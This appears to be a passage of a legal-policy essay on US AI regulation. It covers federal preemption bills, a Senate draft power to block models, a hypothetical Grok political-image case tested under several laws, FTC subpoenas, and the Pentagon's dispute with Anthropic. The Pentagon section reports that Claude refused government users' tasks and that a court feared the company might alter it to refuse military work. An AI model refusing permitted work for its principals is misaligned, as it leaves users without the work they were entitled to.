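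The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave two examples of California provisions that would be preempted. One is AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The other is part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, sound and video their systems generate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could also preempt all three frontier laws.

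Development would be difficult to separate from deployment in a statute like SB 53. A large developer must have a framework that covers models it is still building or using internally, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases a model to the public. A court might therefore suspend the framework requirement but keep the reporting requirement. If the pause began in early 2027, it could also postpone Illinois's audits from 2028 until 2030.

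The draft would also create federal requirements for frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains, and give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, a basis in statute. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

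Obernolte and Trahan moved part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Its sponsors say these standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

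Preemption does not necessarily reduce officials' discretion. The White House's March proposal would end state regulation of AI development but preserve laws of general application, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. It would probably preempt SB 53 but could leave in place the unfair competition law that California is using against OpenAI. Developers would then lose SB 53's definition of whom it covers and its cap on fines, while the attorney general could still enforce the much vaguer unfair competition law.

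### The Senate draft and the power to block a model

Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger federal power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a draft bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

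California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power in force. The closest a state has come is the release ban in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, but New York soon replaced that text. Under that ban, the attorney general would still have needed a court order to stop a release. The emergency shutdown power that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November is only a proposal.

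Under the Senate draft as Reuters described it, officials could apparently act first and leave the company to sue. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year. If a judge took 90 days to overturn a mistaken decision, the company would lose about $247 million in sales.

The standard of review would matter as much as the right to sue. Since *Loper Bright*, federal judges interpret statutes for themselves, but they often defer to an agency's technical findings and are especially cautious about national security. A company might therefore find it much easier to win a dispute over whether the law covered its model than one over how dangerous the model was.

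Blocking a release may still be the only effective remedy for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The limits that would suit California's proposed shutdown power, such as written reasons and a prompt hearing, would also suit a power to block releases. CSIS suggested that the states' experiments could serve as a blueprint for federal legislation, but those experiments include no working example of such a power.

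In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules, as they can with the minimum wage. Their proposal would preserve the state laws and the differences between them, which the December order was meant to end.

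*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, in which Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns publicly. By September 14, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have. Congress had enacted neither the House proposals nor a Senate bill by early December, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

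## One dispute tested under each law: a model whose speech officials dislike

In August 2024, commenters on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* argued about whether the bill would let a governor shut down xAI's chatbot, Grok, over a misleading political image. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that month that Elon Musk's social network X, known for light moderation, had just released a version of Grok that could generate pictures.

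The critic who proposed the example imagined Governor Newsom seeing such an image, calling it a threat to democracy and phoning the attorney general. In this scenario, the attorney general objects that SB 1047 deals only with catastrophes, and the governor asks what could be more catastrophic. The critic thought the clause on "other grave harms to public safety and security" could easily cover the image, and expected California's judges to read the clause however was politically convenient.

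Defenders of the bill replied that its definition of critical harm was too specific for that. One was confident that the courts would hold the state to the text, and offered to bet on it. The critic then predicted instead that officials would act mostly through guidance, publishing "best practices" on misinformation and deceptive images. A defender called this a much weaker claim, because a company may ignore such advice, unlike a court judgment against it.

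### Could the attorney general win?

Suppose that Grok is a covered model under the enrolled text of SB 1047, and that the attorney general agrees to sue. The attorney general would ask a California superior court, the state's trial court, for an injunction against Grok's image tool. This would require showing a violation, most plausibly that xAI had released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An image that misleads voters doesn't kill anyone or destroy anything, so the case would depend on the catch-all provision, which covers only harms as severe as the listed ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a similar distinction when it contrasted SB 1047 with state measures against misinformation, abuse and discrimination.

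Even if the catch-all did not defeat the suit, the First Amendment probably would. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. Early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say that it is. But a person who asks a model for a political picture and posts it is speaking, and a state that removes the model because officials dislike the pictures restricts that person's speech.

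California has already tried openly to restrict deceptive political images. In July 2024 Musk shared a doctored campaign video of Kamala Harris, and Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal. In September he signed a law against materially deceptive election content. About two weeks later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. An attorney general who relied on a vague clause in a law about mass casualties would have a weaker case than the state had in *Kohls*.

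xAI could also argue that the catch-all was too vague. Due process forbids a state to punish people under a law that gives no fair warning of what it prohibits, or that lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in laws that affect speech, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). They might well uphold the catch-all in a case about a new kind of physical disaster. In a case about a political image, a judge would have good reason to read it narrowly and avoid the constitutional problem, despite the bill's instruction to construe it liberally.

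The critic distrusted California's judges, but xAI could take its free speech claim to federal court if it filed before the attorney general sued. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later cases, federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once a state enforcement suit is under way.

The attorney general could instead search xAI's paperwork for a real defect, such as incomplete test records, and sue over that without mentioning the image. xAI would then have to prove a hidden motive. Under *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), someone who claims that officials brought a criminal charge in retaliation for speech must show that the officials lacked probable cause. It is less clear how far that rule extends to civil suits, but a company that has broken the law will find retaliation hard to prove. This kind of suit is much more plausible than one based on the catch-all, and it is possible under any law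 that imposes duties on developers.

### Pressure through guidance

The prediction about guidance was more realistic than the one about a shutdown. SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency's guidance to be consistent with NIST's, and in July 2024 NIST published a list of generative AI risks that included "information integrity", its term for misinformation and related problems. An agency that borrowed from NIST could have fulfilled the critic's prediction without any political motive. A year later the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework, so the same requirement might then have led California to leave misinformation out of its guidance.

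xAI would only have had to consider such guidance, and could have recorded that political images have nothing to do with critical harm. If officials had treated the advice as compulsory, the company could have challenged the agency under California's Administrative Procedure Act for skipping public comment.

But a company may comply with advice that it could lawfully ignore. A developer loses little by adding a filter that refuses to draw politicians, while a dispute with the state could last for months. The Supreme Court addressed such pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional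 censorship.

A more recent case involved the New York department that now houses DIGIT. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, while head of the Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with gun groups, partly through official guidance letters and partly by offering leniency over unrelated violations. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

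Proving the pressure is often difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing because they could not adequately connect the platforms' decisions to the officials' pressure. xAI would be in a better position because it would know what officials had said to it. But a company that complies quietly has little reason to sue, and its users may never learn why the model changed.

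### The same image under the later laws

SB 53 gives an official much less discretion. It has no catch-all provision, and no agency can write safety guidance under it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in July 2025 that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not even require a developer to be able to shut its model down. The attorney general could sue xAI for breaking its own safety framework, and a framework might contain a promise about political content. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. xAI would answer that such a promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and it could avoid the dispute by leaving the promise out of its framework.

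New York's DIGIT could ask for more, because it can require additional information from developers. If it proposed a rule making xAI report how Grok decides which political images to refuse, it would have to invite public comment. xAI could then challenge the rule in the state's trial court, arguing that it falls outside a law about catastrophic risk. In federal court, the company could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the ruling on hate speech reports. An informal telephone call would be harder to challenge than a rule, though the department's lawyers know from *Vullo* that such a call is legally risky.

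In Illinois, the emergency agency could only add questions to its disclosure form, and the yearly auditor would have no reason to examine political images.

Biden's 2023 order would have let officials ask more intrusive questions than any of the state laws. It required companies to report certain tests of whether people could use their software to influence events, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule covered any activity that raised national security concerns. An official who considered election disinformation a national security concern could have demanded xAI's internal tests. If xAI had refused, a federal district court would probably have enforced narrow questions about foreign governments' use of Grok and rejected questions about American political opinion. Even if xAI had lost, it would only have had to answer the questions.

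Trump's June 2026 order covers models based on their hacking ability, so Grok's political images are irrelevant to it. An official with a grudge could still delay a test or leave xAI out of discussions about trusted partners. Because the scheme is voluntary, either decision would be difficult to challenge. If xAI had evidence of a threat, it could bring a claim like the NRA's, which challenged an official's coercion rather than a formal agency decision.

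| Law | What an official could demand | Where xAI could contest it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled text | An injunction against the image tool, under the catch-all | California superior court, or federal court if xAI sued first | xAI wins, though guidance might still influence it |
| SB 53 | Nothing about the image itself; a penalty if xAI broke its own framework | California superior court, or federal court if xAI sued first | The state loses unless it finds a real breach |
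| RAISE Act, final text | Additional reports, by regulation | New York trial court, or federal court on free speech | A court strikes down a rule aimed at political content |
| Illinois act | More information on the disclosure form; a penalty for a real breach | Illinois circuit court, or federal court on free speech | A demand about political content fails |
| Biden's 2023 order, while in force | Test results and answers to further questions | Federal district court | xAI answers some security questions and leaves Grok unchanged |
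| Trump's June 2026 order | Nothing binding; officials could make informal requests | Federal district court, if xAI could prove coercion | Probably no ruling, because xAI complies or has no decision to challenge |

### Emergency orders and consumer protection

One defender suggested in the 2024 exchange that a governor would do better to declare an emergency than to invoke SB 1047. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor can proclaim an emergency when conditions such as fire, epidemic, riot or cyberterrorism put people and property in extreme peril. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law without a judge's prior approval. In a 2021 case about Newsom's pandemic orders, a state appeals court confirmed that the governor can use these powers to make new rules as well as suspend old ones.

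An emergency order would therefore be faster than a lawsuit, but just as hard to defend. A misleading picture is not extreme peril, and the First Amendment still applies during an emergency. The act forbids the governor to commandeer newspapers or broadcasters, which suggests that legislators foresaw some risk to free speech. Legislators can also end an emergency by resolution. xAI could ask a judge within days to temporarily block the order, and the judge would probably agree.

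The FTC has a more practical power, because it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios). In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary of the Axios report in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, described growing public concern about frontier models as the background to the demands.

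On October 26, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors, the commission also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

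The FTC did not need a compute threshold or a definition of catastrophic harm to send these demands. It can ask about events that SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company can ask the commission to withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges generally do so if the agency has authority over the subject and the documents are reasonably relevant.

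To investigate Grok's political images, the FTC would need to connect them to a commercial practice. If xAI advertised Grok as a truthful source, an official could ask for the evidence behind that claim, including tests of Grok's political answers. xAI could reply that the FTC's real purpose was to punish speech. That argument succeeded, at least at first, for Media Matters, which had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the FTC's demand for the group's documents, finding that it was probably retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI would find the argument harder to make because the 2026 demands concern safety incidents, not opinions.

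### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two federal courts have disagreed about whether officials punished an AI company for its speech. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow it "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms.

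Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing any business with it. Calvert (2026) explained in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that Anthropic's free speech claim depended on whether officials had punished it for publicly expressing its views and sticking to them.

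Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes. Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there and in a California district court on March 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures within three weeks, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied heavily on the officials' words, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a complaint in a department memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

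Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. The day after the department completed the designation, an under secretary told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the department had no authority to make contractors cut unrelated ties with Anthropic, but that it remained free to choose another supplier.

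The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on September 25, by a 2–1 vote. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had kept working with it and included it in a $200 million contract. In the majority's view, the department acted only because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) noted that the dissenting judge concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, and so did not decide the free speech question.

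That 2018 statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words described different threats.

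The petition's warning is plausible, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. But the majority also relied on facts specific to Anthropic. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

A future administration that disliked Grok's politics could try the same approach. It would have more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since it may generally choose which products to buy. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" already requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which officials have to interpret. But the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the government may not end a contract to punish a company's opinions. Both courts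 in the Anthropic dispute accepted that principle but disagreed about the government's motive. An official who gives a technical or contractual reason and doesn't mention politics will therefore be harder to defeat in court than the governor in the 2024 example.

The dispute also shows how much a company can lose while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic waited 200 days for that court's final decision, which went against it.

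The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
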